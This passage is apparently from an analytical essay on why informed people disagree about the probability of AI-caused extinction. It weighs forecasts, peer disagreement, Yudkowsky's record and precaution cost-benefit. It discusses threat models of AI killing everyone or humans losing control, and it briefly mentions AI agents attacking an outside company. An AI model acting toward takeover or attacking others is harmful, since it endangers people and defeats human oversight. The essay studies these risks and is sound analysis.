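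Insurers estimate your chance of a car accident from the records of similar drivers, which statisticians call a reference class. No reference class is perfect, but choosing another might change the estimate by only about 20%. For AI, forecasters have tried using the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps us predict whether people will build a superintelligence or lose control of it, which are the main uncertainties.

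A well-tested theory can make up for a lack of past cases. Astronomers have recorded thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use them to work out how often much larger ones should happen. Data from nuclear tests help show how big an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no such theory for AI. Cappelen and colleagues use their four ways humanity might survive to produce rough estimates of the chance of destruction, but these rest on guesses about how likely each one is to fail, and multiplying guesses doesn't make them more reliable.

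That leaves the forecaster's own judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record may not support it, because skill at forecasting one subject may not carry over to another. A record of predicting many elections correctly, for example, wouldn't make you believe a forecaster who announced that aliens would land within a year.

They add that a forecaster's track record is very little evidence of how they handle rare events. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it, while G never reports less than 1%, however unlikely the event. The two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under one common scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F would score better than G.

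That number overstates the problem, because only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%. Suppose you asked G only about one-in-a-million events, 300 of them, all independent. Almost certainly none would happen. If each really had a 1% chance, the probability that none would happen would be only about 5%, so this test would expose G fairly quickly. But a forecaster who passed it with questions about floods and plane crashes might still be a poor judge of AI, so the difficulty of transferring skill from one subject to another is the more serious problem.

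In the Doom Debates episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), the podcaster Liron Shapira accused the essay of misunderstanding Bayesian probability. This seems unfair, since Narayanan and Kapoor question only whether these particular probabilities are good enough for public policy. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, makes the better point that probabilities let people track who predicts AI progress accurately. Narayanan and Kapoor agree about progress, and think forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects can be useful to governments because forecasters can build a track record on them.

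That concession weakens their case. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel thought faster progress would make a catastrophe much more likely. If forecasts of progress are usable, they give you a reason to raise or lower an estimate of catastrophe, even one that began as a guess. Narayanan and Kapoor are probably right that nobody can justify choosing 20% over 10%, or 0.1% over 0.5%, but that doesn't mean evidence can't justify revising the estimates.

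Narayanan and Kapoor's argument doesn't favour Paul either, because his 0.1% has no better reference class, theory or record behind it than Ines's 20%. But they don't always treat the two sides alike. They write that if you trust any figures from the 2022 tournament, you should trust the superforecasters', because experts usually forecast worse than people with training in forecasting. But in the 2025 accuracy study, the two groups did about equally well overall, and the experts did better on AI. Narayanan and Kapoor also write that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk. Aryeh Englander, a reader, asked in a comment on the site, then called AI Snake Oil, how they could be confident of that if the risk is so uncertain.

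Sceptics argue that high estimates deserve closer examination than low ones, because people who use high estimates to argue for restrictions on freedom should carry the burden of proof. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), Kapoor and Narayanan similarly hold that governments need a stronger justification for acting against harms that haven't happened yet. This may be a good rule for governments, but a rule about who has to justify a policy gives no reason to believe that the risk is 0.1%.

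### Reasons to think the risk is low

A sceptic who wants to claim the risk is low needs arguments about AI itself. The sceptics in the 2023 project relied mainly on how slowly the world usually changes. One could try to support this by counting the deaths AI has caused so far and extending the trend. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal points out that this would probably give a very low chance of extinction, but the estimate would describe today's AI, and people are worried about future AI.

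Some forecasters in the 2022 tournament argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult, because millions of people live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. That is a good reason to think extinction less likely than other catastrophes. It isn't evidence against people surviving but permanently losing control, an outcome that many surveys combine with extinction in a single question.

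In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. The BBC then spoke to sceptics who had worked at OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind. Mesazhi's *Jo të gjithë punonjësit e AI-së besojnë se inteligjenca artificiale mund të zhdukë njerëzimin*, an Albanian account of the BBC's report, mentions replies such as "Lol". A former OpenAI employee who knew Coxon thought the fear was exaggerated because it came with so little detail and evidence. Colin Fraser, a data scientist at Meta, said there was no real evidence that AI models would inevitably pursue goals that lead to people's deaths.

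Fraser's point works against someone who is certain of doom, but Ines gives an 80% chance that no catastrophe will happen. The complaint about detail is fairer. Coxon had suggested that AI agents might make and use biological weapons, without explaining how. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* makes a similar demand, on the grounds that new dangers usually turn out to look much like older ones when you examine the actual route to a predicted catastrophe. A detailed story would let people check whether the danger is real, but it would also be less probable than the general claim it illustrates, because every added detail could be wrong. A lack of detail is therefore only weak evidence that the general claim is false.

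Another of the BBC's interviewees, Rishub Jain, spent seven years at DeepMind and founded an AI safety research company in 2026. He thought people in the industry were joking partly because they had heard the warnings for years. His explanation doesn't show that the warnings are wrong. Jain wants companies to prevent more concrete dangers, such as hackers getting round a model's safeguards.

TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) reports that Hubinger and Samuel Marks, another research leader at Anthropic, agreed with Coxon. Marks said that more senior staff tend to be more concerned. This isn't survey evidence, but it shows that people who have worked inside the leading companies disagree too, so an outsider can't assume that inside knowledge would settle the matter.

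Several sceptics doubt that dangerous AI will arrive soon, or at all. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, asserts that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create it. Olson, in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*, quotes Amjad Masad, who runs the software company Replit, predicting bottlenecks that "will take years to solve". The psychologist Steven Pinker argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing. He thinks any system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that as a matter of common sense GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3, even if the word "intelligent" is slightly inaccurate in some obscure sense. He expects later models to continue the trend until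 AI surpasses people.

Narayanan and Kapoor make related arguments in *AI as Normal Technology*, and the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, answers them in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. Narayanan and Kapoor think intelligence is too poorly defined to place humans and machines on one scale. The AI Futures Project replies that size is also hard to define, yet a jumbo jet is clearly larger than a person. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect safety concerns to slow AI down, as with self-driving cars, which took more than two decades to develop. The AI Futures Project points out that teenagers learn to drive in a few months. It concludes that the cars took so long because AI needed so much data, and that this need could fall. It also expects the boldest users, including AI companies, to adopt new systems long before cautious hospitals do.

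The comparison with size is a good answer to the claim that superintelligence is meaningless. The answer about driving is weaker, because an AI that learns from less data may still have to wait for the results of a drug trial or an economic policy. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis makes it hard to believe that AI can't surpass the best humans in mathematics, but mathematicians don't have to wait for experiments.

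Prakash Narayanan, a commentator (not the co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*), is an extreme example. In *There's ZERO Chance of AI Doom By 2050*, a debate introduced by Shapira, he expects AI to start improving itself within a year and thinks it may already be smarter than any individual human. Yet he puts the chance of doom by 2050 at "literally zero", because he thinks competition and the need for someone to pay for every data centre will stop any single AI from taking over. Competition may well make a takeover less likely, but a probability of exactly zero can't be right for something so uncertain. Evidence changes odds by multiplying them, and zero multiplied by anything is zero, so no warning sign could raise his estimate.

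Some low estimates may also depend on the precautions that worried people want. One reader of Hanania's article suggests that optimistic forecasters may expect governments to ban or restrict AI. Suppose Paul thinks the risk would be 2% without regulation and zero with it, and he is 95% sure that regulation will come. His overall estimate is then 0.1%, but that doesn't mean regulation is unnecessary. Such an expectation is plausible, since in mid-2026 the Forecasting Research Institute's median expert gave a 75% chance that a government would restrict the release of an AI system by 2034. Another reader, commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, compares this to an asteroid on course for Earth. If we were sure to deflect it, the chance of disaster would be about zero, but only because we were going to act.

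There are real arguments for a low estimate, but informed people have considered them and still think the risk is high. Paul therefore faces the same problem as Ines. If they are peers, the disagreement is a reason for him to raise his estimate.

### Are high estimates inflated?

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that high estimates reflect who makes them. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and that belief makes it easy to imagine AI changing the world for the worse. Among safety researchers, a high estimate can become a way to show commitment to the cause. In most fields, results would eventually correct a shared bias. If election forecasters always favoured the party in power, a few elections would expose their bias, but forecasts of extinction can't be tested this way.

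A similar bias can affect the arguments themselves. If a hundred people spend their careers looking for ways AI could cause a catastrophe, and ten spend theirs looking for reasons it won't, the list of dangers will probably be longer even if the two cases are equally strong. An outsider who compares the lists will then overestimate the risk.

One example of selection is a set of interviews that Palisade Research, a non-profit that warns about AI, published in 2026. It spoke to 12 current and former employees of leading AI companies, several of whom thought extinction a serious possibility. According to SMARTmania, Palisade itself says the sample isn't representative, because it found people through its own contacts, most of those who agreed to take part had something to say, and members of safety teams were over-represented.

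But to show that estimates in general are too high, a sceptic needs evidence that selection works mainly in one direction. People who are frightened of AI may refuse to build it, or resign as Coxon did, leaving the companies with calmer staff. The incentives are mixed too. Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* notes that speaking out can lead to book deals and podcast appearances, but that warnings from staff could lead to pauses that cost their companies revenue.

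The claim about forecasters looks especially weak. Narayanan and Kapoor think that forecasters as a group are probably biased towards high estimates, because forecasting attracts people who worry about existential risk. But the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament gave much lower estimates than the experts, and few had attended an effective altruism meeting. Some may have been biased towards low estimates. One participant, commenting at Astral Codex Ten, recalled a group member who said that an existential catastrophe couldn't happen unless God decided to end the world. This is a single unconfirmed recollection, but it suggests that a forecasting group can include people who rule out the risk for reasons unrelated to AI.

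Narayanan and Kapoor suggest that scoring also pushes estimates up. A common rule, the logarithmic score, gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster should report the higher end of her range. Suppose she thinks a risk is equally likely to be 0.01% or 1%. Her best answer under this rule is about 0.5%, which is proportionally much closer to 1% than to 0.01%. But that is the average of the two possibilities and the probability she ought to have, so the rule hasn't inflated her estimate.

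Survey evidence on selection is hard to interpret. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, as cited in a book review that Currier quotes on a blog, those who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, against 5% for those who had thought little about it. The gap may exist because worried people choose to think about the subject, which would make 9% inflated, or because the arguments persuade people who study them, which would make 5% too low. Surveying the same people before and after they studied the arguments could help to separate the two explanations.

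Even strong selection wouldn't justify an estimate as low as Paul's. If 20% were ten times too high, the right figure would be 2%, still 20 times his estimate.

### What should an outsider do?

Most people have no estimate of their own. Hanania asks how they should respond to experts whose estimates range from 0.1% to 100%. He thinks you can usually trust experts when they agree, but here they don't. An outsider is in the same position as Oliver, the bystander in Lewis's example about the tree.

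Oliver could at least take the middle, and an outsider can do something similar. Hanania observes that the estimates in a 2022 survey were spread roughly evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, meaning that about as many fell between 0.1% and 1% as between 10% and 100%. If they were spread exactly evenly, the median would be about 3%, the average would be about 14%, and a third of the experts would be below 1%. The median and average are too far apart to support a precise answer, but an outsider who thinks the risk is below 1% has sided with the lowest third and needs a reason to trust them over the rest.

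An outsider who has already taken superforecasters' low estimate of AI risk into account learns little when a new survey of the same people gives the same figure. A writer quoted on a comment page at Astral Codex Ten said he had lowered his own estimate the last time superforecasters reported a low risk, and wasn't going to do so every time.

Another option is to study the arguments, as the mathematician Timothy Gowers describes doing in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026). He had worried more about climate change than about AI, but he knew that many very intelligent people disagreed with him and had thought much more about AI than he had. When Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won a Fields Medal, left mathematical research to work on AI safety, he invited Gowers to advise his new institute. Gowers accepted because he didn't know how worried he should be, and decided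 it was time to think the question through.

Gowers's response is sensible for someone with the time and training, and it avoids relying on how many experts hold each view, since they may have influenced one another. But it can't end the disagreement. If he comes to agree with Ines, he will be one more informed person on her side, and he will still have to consider why others who studied the same arguments agreed with Paul.

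## How do researchers worried about AI risk reply?

Some worried researchers deny that the people who disagree with them are peers. Others treat the disagreement itself as a warning sign, or argue that precautions make sense even if nobody knows how large the risk is. The first reply would help Ines most, because if the sceptics aren't her peers, she may not have to change her 20% estimate at all.

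### Yudkowsky and Aschenbrenner

Eliezer Yudkowsky did as much as anyone to develop the arguments about AI risk, and he now thinks AI is almost certain to kill everyone. In 2026 Mowshowitz recorded a dispute about what happened when Yudkowsky first met Leopold Aschenbrenner. At the time, Aschenbrenner thought Yudkowsky expected AGI too soon, though he later became known for predicting it by 2027 himself. The people Aschenbrenner respected, especially at Open Philanthropy, expected it around 2050.

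By Yudkowsky's account, Aschenbrenner asked him why he wasn't moving at all towards the view of so many smart people, and told him he wasn't even pretending to be rational. Yudkowsky answered that he didn't consider those people his epistemic peers, and Aschenbrenner looked at him with contempt and walked away.

When this story drew criticism, Yudkowsky said that people had misunderstood the term "epistemic peer". Philosophers use it for someone as likely as you are to be right, but he thinks they use it for someone so impressive that you would defer to them in your own field without hearing an argument. Such a person would be your superior. Mowshowitz makes the same correction, but adds that you should split the difference with a peer only until you hear their reasons, and then judge the reasons. Conciliationists would disagree, since they think the two meteorologists should split the difference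 even after sharing their data and models.

By his own definition, Yudkowsky was only refusing to take other people's word for it, which is hardly arrogant, but by the philosophers' definition he was denying that they were as likely as he was to be right. He does seem to think they were less likely to be right. In his fictionalised version of the conversation, his character says that he is a better forecaster, that he has already taken the other side's arguments into account, and that they haven't understood his.

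If Yudkowsky's critics really hadn't understood his arguments, that could be a reason, independent of the disagreement, to discount their view, because anyone could test their understanding by asking them to explain what he thinks. Ines can't use this reason against Paul, because he can state her case fairly. To show that he forecasts better than his critics, Yudkowsky would need a better forecasting record.

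### Can understanding someone's reasons cancel their opinion?

Mowshowitz accepts that other people's opinions are evidence. But he thinks a smart, informed person's belief can stop being evidence for you once you have thought enough about the question and about why that person holds the belief. Yudkowsky explained the reasoning behind this idea in *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007).

In his example, a sprinkler runs for a tenth of the night and is the only thing that makes the pavement slippery. When the sprinkler is on, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. If all you know is that it's night, the chance is 9%. But if you already know that the sprinkler is on, learning that it's night leaves the chance at 90%. Statisticians say that the sprinkler "screens off" the night.

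Yudkowsky thinks arguments screen off expert opinion, meaning that once you know the arguments for a claim completely, an expert's belief in it should tell you very little more. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts believe it because they have seen those arguments.

Yudkowsky accepts that this never works perfectly. An expert is more likely to know about any evidence on the other side, and may use decades of experience to judge whether a step in an argument is sound. He would give slightly more weight to a statement about probability from E. T. Jaynes, a leading authority, than to the same statement from himself. The economist Robin Hanson commented that people rarely give their full case, and that the arguments they present are often a small part of what convinced them.

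You can know the whole argument and still misjudge it. In Christensen's restaurant example, your friend has the same figures as you, but her answer is still evidence about whether you did the sum correctly. Knowing the argument would leave you nothing to learn from other people's opinions of it only if you couldn't make a mistake about it.

A critic's opinion should matter more when the argument is harder to check. If you judge simple algebra correctly 95% of the time, and a critic who makes mistakes independently of yours is right 60% of the time, her disagreement should lower your confidence only from 95% to 93%. But if you are right only 70% of the time about long arguments concerning AI, the same critic's disagreement should lower your confidence from 70% to 61%. Yudkowsky once found a small error in one of Jaynes's books, and he could reasonably trust his own algebra over Jaynes's authority.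 Ines has nothing so easy to check, so Paul's opinion should matter to her even if she has studied all his reasons and thinks she is the better judge.

Mowshowitz's claim is more convincing when you know that someone would hold an opinion whether or not it was true. If a company's spokesman would call its product safe regardless, you learn nothing about the product when he does. Mowshowitz also mentions social pressure and people who repeat one another. These reasons for discounting an opinion are independent of the disagreement, and Ines can use them against anyone they apply to.

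But he also lists having checked the experts' reasoning and found it bad. He warns against deciding that people aren't your peers just because you disagree with them, yet he thinks you can downgrade them for bad arguments. If those arguments are the ones in dispute, Paul can downgrade Ines in the same way. Lewis would let Ines report 20% as her own reading of the evidence, but would ask why she trusts that reading over Paul's.

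### Yudkowsky's record

The researcher Ben Garfinkel puts the risk of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI this century in the low-to-mid single digits, in percent. In *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), he reviews some of Yudkowsky's past predictions and recommends reading Yudkowsky's arguments but giving his estimates no more weight than those of other smart people who have spent a long time on the subject.

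In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that advanced nanotechnology would arrive by 2010, and thought it would lead to human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his small team to build an AI that surpassed humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In a 2008 debate with Hanson, he imagined a few programmers in a basement having deep insights and building an AI that could rewrite its own code. He thought this would need little computing power. AI has instead advanced through enormous amounts of computing power and data, as Hanson's side of the debate would suggest. But Hanson also praised a project that now looks like a dead end.

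Garfinkel acknowledged that he had chosen bad predictions and that a complete review would look better for Yudkowsky. A list chosen this way can't show how often someone is right. Some of the predictions were also tentative. Yudkowsky called his date for nanotechnology a guess, and a wrong guess is weaker evidence of overconfidence than a wrong prediction made with certainty. But the 1999 forecast closely resembles his current one, because both predict that a new technology will soon kill everyone.

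Garfinkel later said he hadn't supported his main conclusion properly, because he hadn't weighed the failed predictions against Yudkowsky's long experience and his role in developing the arguments. He also admitted he had used the first examples that came to mind, and said he might now leave one out. But he still thought the examples suggested a bias towards dramatic, overconfident predictions.

Garfinkel also held that the first person to take an idea seriously isn't necessarily the best judge of whether it is true. For example, the first person to suspect that covid came from a laboratory may not be the most reliable source on it now. Pioneers can become attached to their theories, and some are early only because they are too confident. He would still give pioneers somewhat more weight than other people, unless there was evidence against them.

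Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied that a mixed record is unavoidable for original thinkers, and that people without obvious failures have often made no big claims. He agreed that Yudkowsky tends to be overconfident, but thought that deferring to people is mainly useful for learning which ideas to take seriously, and that Yudkowsky has been exceptionally good at finding such ideas.

Garfinkel answered that originality and accuracy are different, and that it matters whether the risk is 5% or 99%. Rohin Shah, who took part in the same discussion, gave an example that supports him. If AI were 99.99% certain to kill everyone, preventing an extinction-level pandemic would make a lasting difference in only one case out of 10,000. At Ines's 20%, it would do so in four out of five. Someone can follow Ngo's advice when choosing a research topic, but needs a probability to divide money between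 AI and pandemics. Yudkowsky's record of original ideas gives Ines little reason to trust his probability.

### Does being right about timing show reliability about extinction?

Yudkowsky thinks events have shown that he was right and Open Philanthropy was wrong about when AI would arrive. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the foundation, gave a 10% chance that "transformative AI" would arrive by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. Yudkowsky rejected her method and said her dates were too late. In the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2026), Alexander agrees that a date in the 2050s no longer seems plausible. But he thinks most of the other assumptions that Cotra's critics challenged have held up, and he credits her with predicting the current AI boom.

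Yudkowsky's own forecasts are harder to score. In 2017 he made a bet at even odds with the economist Bryan Caplan that AI would kill everyone by 2030, though he wasn't entirely serious. In a discussion that began with Yudkowsky's *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), a critic used this bet to argue that Cotra's dates might not turn out worse than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky replied that it is better to say "I don't know" than to give wrong answers. That is often true, but someone who gives no dates can't claim a record of accurate ones, so he can claim credit only for saying that Cotra's were too late.

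Suppose the bet meant that Yudkowsky gave a 50% chance of transformative AI by about 2030, and Cotra 10%. The result will favour his forecast by 5 to 1 if it arrives by then, and hers by 1.8 to 1 if it doesn't. Cotra defined transformative AI as software that could make the world economy grow about ten times as fast, or 20–30% a year. That hasn't happened yet, so the comparison isn't settled, even though AI's recent progress makes her median look late.

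Comments in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* also suggest that the experts whom Aschenbrenner wanted Yudkowsky to follow were less united than they looked. One person recalled a private talk in 2018 at which about two people close to the foundation wanted to take early dates for AI seriously. They asked listeners to keep this secret because they feared it would encourage others to build AI. Another said that many of the foundation's staff expected AI sooner than the public figures suggested and put the risk of disaster above 10%. If these accounts are right, anyone who deferred to the published view deferred to one that many of the experts didn't hold. This supports Mowshowitz's warning that people say things for many reasons. But it also means that Yudkowsky would not have had to move as far as Aschenbrenner supposed to reach the experts' real opinions.

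Even if Yudkowsky was right about timing, that is fairly weak evidence about extinction. People can accept that AGI will come early and still think the risk is low, as the superforecasters in the 2022 tournament did when they assumed that AGI would exist by 2070. Larsen's argument has the same problem, because he used the superforecasters' poor record on AI progress to dismiss their views on risk.

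How Yudkowsky reached his view on timing also matters. Garfinkel notes that the early arguments for AI risk relied heavily on a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, and that many researchers have since moved away from this idea. Someone who is right about when AI will arrive but wrong about how people will build it has shown less skill than someone right about both. The chance of extinction depends a good deal on how people build it, because gradual progress gives them more time to notice and correct problems.

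Aschenbrenner's later career shows how someone can be right about the direction of a change and still be too confident. In August 2021 he put the chance of AGI by 2070 at only 25%. He changed his mind and started a hedge fund to bet on rapid progress in AI. Mowshowitz thinks many of the trades were excellent, but the fund had borrowed too much, and its assets fell from $45 billion to $10 billion. Yudkowsky could similarly be right that most people underestimate the danger but wrong to think doom is almost certain.

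His criticism of Cotra is still some evidence for Ines. It shows that a respected group can be wrong about AI while a critic outside it is right, so Paul shouldn't dismiss her just because many experts agree with him. But it doesn't entitle Ines to ignore Paul.

### Is disagreement a sign of danger?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote a book together about the danger of superintelligence, think the disagreement shows that AI research is still at a stage like alchemy. In *But experts don't all agree about the risks!*, they argue that experts in a mature field don't disagree this much about what a machine will do. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for the research behind modern AI. Hinton and Bengio warn that superintelligence could be a disaster, while LeCun dismisses the idea.

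AI developers can make a system more capable without understanding how it does what it does, because they grow it through training rather than designing its inner workings by hand. Other technologies are usually safer while they are immature. Physicists who were still arguing about the basic properties of matter, for example, were nowhere near making an atomic bomb, because they couldn't build one without understanding how it works. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine physicists who could instead grow ever larger bombs that they didn't understand. If most of the best physicists warned that the bombs might kill distant civilians and the rest laughed at them, the disagreement would hardly be reassuring.

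They also compare AI with the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs. They estimate that roughly all its scientists would have agreed that global thermonuclear war presented a substantial risk of global catastrophe. The comparison is inexact, because those scientists could agree about what such a war would do and still disagree about whether it would happen. Most AI researchers would probably agree that a superintelligence trying to kill everyone would be a catastrophe, but they disagree about whether anyone will build one and what it will try to do. Part of that disagreement is about companies and governments, so a better understanding of AI systems wouldn't settle it.

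Disagreement among experts is better evidence that the risk is uncertain than that it is high. If nobody understands advanced AI, we should expect experts to disagree about whether it is dangerous. Yudkowsky and Soares concede that the disagreement doesn't prove their case, and tell readers to judge the arguments for themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor start from a similar observation, that there is no well-tested theory of AI catastrophe, and conclude that governments shouldn't rely on estimates of the risk.

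The field's immaturity can still make the risk higher, because people who don't understand a system are less likely to fix its faults. Suppose there is a 30% chance that developers will build an AI that would cause a catastrophe unless they correct it. If engineers in a mature field would fail to correct it 5% of the time, the overall risk is 1.5%. If engineers in an immature field would fail 60% of the time, the risk is 18%. But the result also depends on the 30% estimate. If Paul thinks the chance of such an AI is only 0.5%, he can agree that the field is immature and still put the overall risk at 0.3%.

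The same ignorance makes extreme confidence hard to justify on either side. Paul's 0.1% and Yudkowsky's near-certainty of doom both seem too precise for a technology that nobody understands. Yudkowsky could answer that you needn't understand a process to expect it to fail. Even someone who knows no chemistry can be sure that an alchemist won't turn lead into gold. That would be a good answer if very few of the ways an AI could turn out avoided killing everyone, just as very few of the alchemist's possible results were gold. Sceptics deny this, and the disagreement among experts can't show that they are wrong.

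### Caution without confidence

The philosopher Richard Chappell thinks you don't have to know how large the risk is before you do something about it. In *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research*, he gives an argument that he calls "ultra-minimal":

1. People will develop superintelligence sooner or later, and there is at least a 1% chance that they will do so within five years.
2. The stakes are so high that we can't be confident humanity would survive for long afterwards.
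3. Even if AI improves gradually, humans could plausibly lose control of their future little by little.
4. We shouldn't neglect credible near-term risks of human extinction or disempowerment.
5. So we urgently need more research and some precautions.

Chappell leaves open which precautions to take. Ines and Paul could both accept his argument without settling who is right, and it applies even to very small risks. Suppose there is a 1% chance that superintelligence will arrive within a decade and a 10% chance that it would then kill everyone. The overall risk would be 0.1%, and Chappell would still count it as a credible danger. Paul gives the same figure for the whole period to 2100, so he can't dismiss the argument just because his estimate is low.

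One reader objected to the first premise by recalling that in 1843 Ada Lovelace warned against exaggerated ideas of what an early design for a computer could do. No general-purpose digital computer was built until 1945. Chappell replied that people in Lovelace's time could have been 99% sure that progress would soon stall and still have taken the other 1% seriously. The first premise has become easier to defend now that AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although great mathematical ability isn't the same as superintelligence.

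How much caution the argument justifies still depends on the probability of catastrophe. Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 100,000 units of whatever people value, and a precaution that uses up 100 units would remove a tenth of the risk. If the risk is 20%, the precaution lowers it to 18%, which is worth 2,000 units. At 1.7%, the probability given by the geometric mean of the two groups' odds, the reduction is worth 170 units. At the sceptics' 0.12%, it is worth 12, less than the precaution uses up.

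The precaution is worth its price if the risk is above 1%, so people only have to agree that the risk is higher than that, not on an exact figure. About three-quarters of the researchers in AI Impacts' latest survey gave 1% or more, though the question had no deadline. Paul wouldn't buy the precaution at his own estimate, but he would if he moved to the geometric mean. If it cost only 10 units, he would buy it without changing his estimate.

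Research can be worth even more than a precaution. Suppose you think the risk is equally likely to be 20% or 0.12%, and a much more expensive precaution costs 1,000 units and again removes a tenth of the risk. The precaution is worth 1,006 units on average, so buying it now gains you only 6. If you could first learn from research which figure was right, you would buy the precaution only when the risk was 20%, and your average gain would be 500. You could therefore pay up to 494 units for the research without being worse off on average. Real research is unlikely to be this conclusive, since even the most useful question in the 2023 project would have closed only about 5% of the gap. Still, the example shows why Chappell recommends research as well as precautions, and why research is most valuable before an expensive decision.

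One reader objected that most safety research achieves nothing, because nobody can study a technology that doesn't exist yet. If this were true, it would be a serious problem, because a precaution costing 100 units that removed only a thousandth of the risk would be worth just 20 units, even to Ines. The objection is weaker for research on controlling existing systems, since AI agents have attacked an outside company. But a high risk doesn't by itself show that a particular measure will reduce it.

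### When precautions are dangerous

Precautions can also create risks. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble* warns that worry about AI could contribute to arms races, sabotage and attacks on data centres. It also argues that effective altruists may be spending too much on AI compared with other dangers. For example, if the collapse of civilisation would be nearly half as bad as extinction, preventing collapse might deserve more of the money.

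Suppose the precaution costing 100 units also adds 0.2 percentage points to the chance of an equally bad war. That costs another 200 units on average:

| Chance of AI catastrophe | Value of the precaution | Net gain if it is safe | Net gain if it also raises the risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 1,900 | 1,700 |
| 1.7% | 170 | 70 | −130 |
| 0.12% | 12 | −88 | −288 |

The danger of war makes little difference to Ines, but it makes the precaution a bad idea for anyone who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1.7%, because the precaution is now worth taking only if that risk is above 3%. People can act without agreeing on the risk, but their disagreement matters much more when the action is itself dangerous.

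Overstating the danger can also do harm. Garfinkel worries that very high estimates could lead people to neglect other risks, make them anxious, and damage the reputation of anyone working on AI safety. In the worst case, he fears that someone who is certain everyone will soon die might do something drastic and harmful. These possible effects don't show that the estimates are wrong, but they are a good reason not to exaggerate the risk to make people careful.

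The measures that politicians proposed in 2026 have very different downsides. The Los Angeles Times article *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* describes two new California laws. One creates a registry of AI auditors, and the other sets up a framework for independent organisations to check whether AI systems comply with state law. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed banning the development of superintelligence until a federal regulator establishes safety rules. Chappell's argument supports the California laws fairly easily, because they have few downsides and should also help with smaller dangers. Justifying a ban requires a higher estimate of the risk, or better evidence that the ban would work, because it could delay medical advances or let a less careful country take the lead.

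The newspaper also reports that optimists point to earlier fears, such as the Y2K computer bug, that came to little because people fixed the problems in time. That is a reason to expect people to deal with AI's dangers too, but it doesn't justify putting less effort into doing so.

### Could the argument justify too much?

If a 1% chance of disaster calls for urgent action, Chappell's reasoning might apply to almost anything that enough people believe. One reader pointed out that 1.2 billion people believe in Hinduism, including far more professors and scientists than believe that AGI is near. The stakes would be very large if they were right, so the same reasoning might require everyone to give Hinduism at least a 1% chance and act accordingly.

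Another reader replied that a supernatural claim conflicts with what we know about physics, while an advanced AI doesn't. Companies are spending enormous sums to build one, and several leading AI scientists take the danger seriously. He also suggested a cautious way to estimate the chance of AGI. A 25% chance over the next hundred years, spread evenly, gives 2.5% per decade. Dividing that by five leaves 0.5% for the next decade, which he thought was still worth worrying about.

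This is a good answer to the comparison with religion, but the problem can arise without supernatural claims, because anyone could demand your money by inventing a large enough disaster. Suppose a stranger says there is a one-in-a-billion risk of losing 1,000 trillion units, and that a precaution costing 100 units would remove a tenth of that risk. By the same calculation, the precaution is worth 100,000 units, far more than the one against AI is worth even to Ines.

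Chappell avoids this by limiting his argument to credible risks, so "credible" has to exclude the stranger's story without excluding AI. Many people who have studied AI closely think the chance of catastrophe is well above 1%, and they can describe how it might happen without contradicting known science. Nobody who has looked into the stranger's story believes it. The disagreement among informed people is therefore some evidence that the risk from AI is credible.

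Even if a risk is credible, money might do more good spent on a different one. Paul could accept that AI is a real danger and still spend his 100 units on preventing pandemics, because he thinks this would do more good than the precaution against AI, from which he expects a benefit of 12 units. If he raised his estimate to 1.7%, he would expect 170 units from the precaution and would have to compare the two again.
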